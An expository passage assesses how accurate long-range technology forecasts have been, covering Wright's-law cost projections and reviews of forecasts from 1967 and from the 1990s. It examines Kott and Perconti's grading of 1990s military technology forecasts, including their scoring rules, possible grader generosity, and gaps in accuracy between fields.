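Newer forecasts, made before the outcomes are known, will test the cost curves. Meng and colleagues published 2030 forecasts for ten energy technologies, and the specialists' ranges are again generally narrower than the models'. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to rockets and forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of this decade and $300 by 2040. With its assumption that payload grows by 13.3% a year, this implies that costs fall by roughly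 60% each time payload doubles. That is more than twice the rate for batteries, so the forecast could easily prove too optimistic if costs start to fall more slowly.

### Accuracy over decades

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020 and collected the results of earlier reviews. The best known of these is a 2013 review by Fye, Mullins and colleagues, which covered forecasts that each named a year for some event. The reviewers accepted an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years in either direction.

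| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye, Mullins and colleagues | 1–10 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| Fye, Mullins and colleagues | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Mental health care, from 1981 | 30 | Scenario correctly expected or ruled out | 72% |
| Computers and communications, from 1967 | 33 | Reviewer's judgment | About 80% |
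| Other fields, from 1967 | 33 | Reviewer's judgment | Below 50% |
| Military technology, from the 1990s | 20–30 | Technology exists anywhere by 2020 | 0.76 on average |

Differences in scoring rules explain most of the table's apparent collapse in accuracy after ten years and recovery after twenty. It is much easier to predict what will exist by a distant date than when it will arrive. For example, if a 1996 forecast said that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, and a company began selling it in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true, because they asked only whether the weapon existed by 2020. The same forecast would fail under the 30% rule, which required the event to fall between about 2013 and 2027.

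The 2013 review is the best evidence here on how accuracy changes with how far ahead a forecast looks, because only it applies the same rule to short and long forecasts. The success rate fell by more than half for longer forecasts, even though the rule allowed them larger errors. But the review excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, and forecasts for one to five years ahead did no better than those for six to ten. The rule allowed short forecasts very little error, less than a year on either side for a three-year forecast, which may hide some of the advantage of looking less far ahead.

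The forecasts in the mental health study come from a Delphi panel, which considered 18 scenarios and expected half of them to happen. The panel was correct on 13 of the 18. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the panel probably had some skill, but a single panel can't show that the Delphi method is better than others.

### Grading vague military forecasts

Kott and Perconti took their forecasts from five sources, including a magazine article, a report for a defence think tank and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They dropped statements too vague to judge, such as "growing role of information", and merged similar ones, which left 81. They also removed the caveats, so "X may be possible if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available by 2020".

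Ten senior US Army scientists independently graded the statements they felt qualified to judge. They counted a statement as entirely true if the technology had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use anywhere in the world, even experimentally. Partial credit ranged from 0.20 to 0.80. For the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, six graders gave 0.5 and one gave 0, presumably because tilt-rotor aircraft existed but served mainly as transports. Where graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

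Graders who know what exists today may read a vague old forecast as a description of it. A 1996 reader of "a robotic ground vehicle will be used as a scout" might have imagined a machine that finds its own way across a battlefield, while a grader in 2018 could accept one that a soldier steers by remote control. Kott and Perconti admit that graders had to guess what the forecasters meant, but reply that agreement between graders was high and that asking whether a technology exists is more objective than asking how much effect it has had.

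Partial credit made little difference. The final grades were 0 or 1 for 71 of the 81 statements, and refusing all partial credit would lower the average only from 0.76 to about 0.69. Too many full marks would be a more serious problem. Agreement between the graders can't rule this out, because all ten were scientists from the same army and may have been generous in the same way. Kott and Perconti, who conclude that such forecasts are useful for planning long-term research, were the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory. Their most generous measure, 89%, counts any statement that pointed to a promising area of research, even if the system didn't exist yet. But removing the caveats and grading in 2018, two years before the deadline, both made the test harder for the forecasters.

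The score also has no baseline, so it is unknown whether another list of plausible weapons from the 1990s would have scored lower. Almost all the statements are predictions that something will exist, so 0.76 is roughly the share of proposed technologies that arrived.

Comparing fields avoids some of these difficulties, because the same graders applied the same rules to all of them. Forecasts about sensors averaged 0.95, those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, those about vehicles and aircraft 0.66, and those about weapons for targets in direct view 0.50. The 38 statements about information technology averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical technology 0.65, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the physical statements form two contradictory pairs, such as one forecast that laser weapons would be available on aircraft and another that they would not. Each pair should average about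 0.5 whatever happens, but excluding all four statements raises the physical average only to about 0.67.

The 1967 forecasts show a similar gap between computing and other fields. Their reviewer, Albright, suggested that steady improvements in the power and cost of computers were already visible in 1967 and made long forecasts possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that semiconductor companies adopted Moore's law as part of their official plan, so the industry may also have helped make its own forecasts come true. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a check of the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review*, judges the magazine's forecasts poor. In line with Albright's explanation, it suggests watching components that are already improving quickly, whereas the magazine had probably looked for advances in science.

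All these reviews leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their study, since an army that fails to foresee an important weapon may be as badly off as one that prepares for a weapon that never arrives. A forecaster could correctly predict ten likely improvements to existing equipment and still miss the most important invention.
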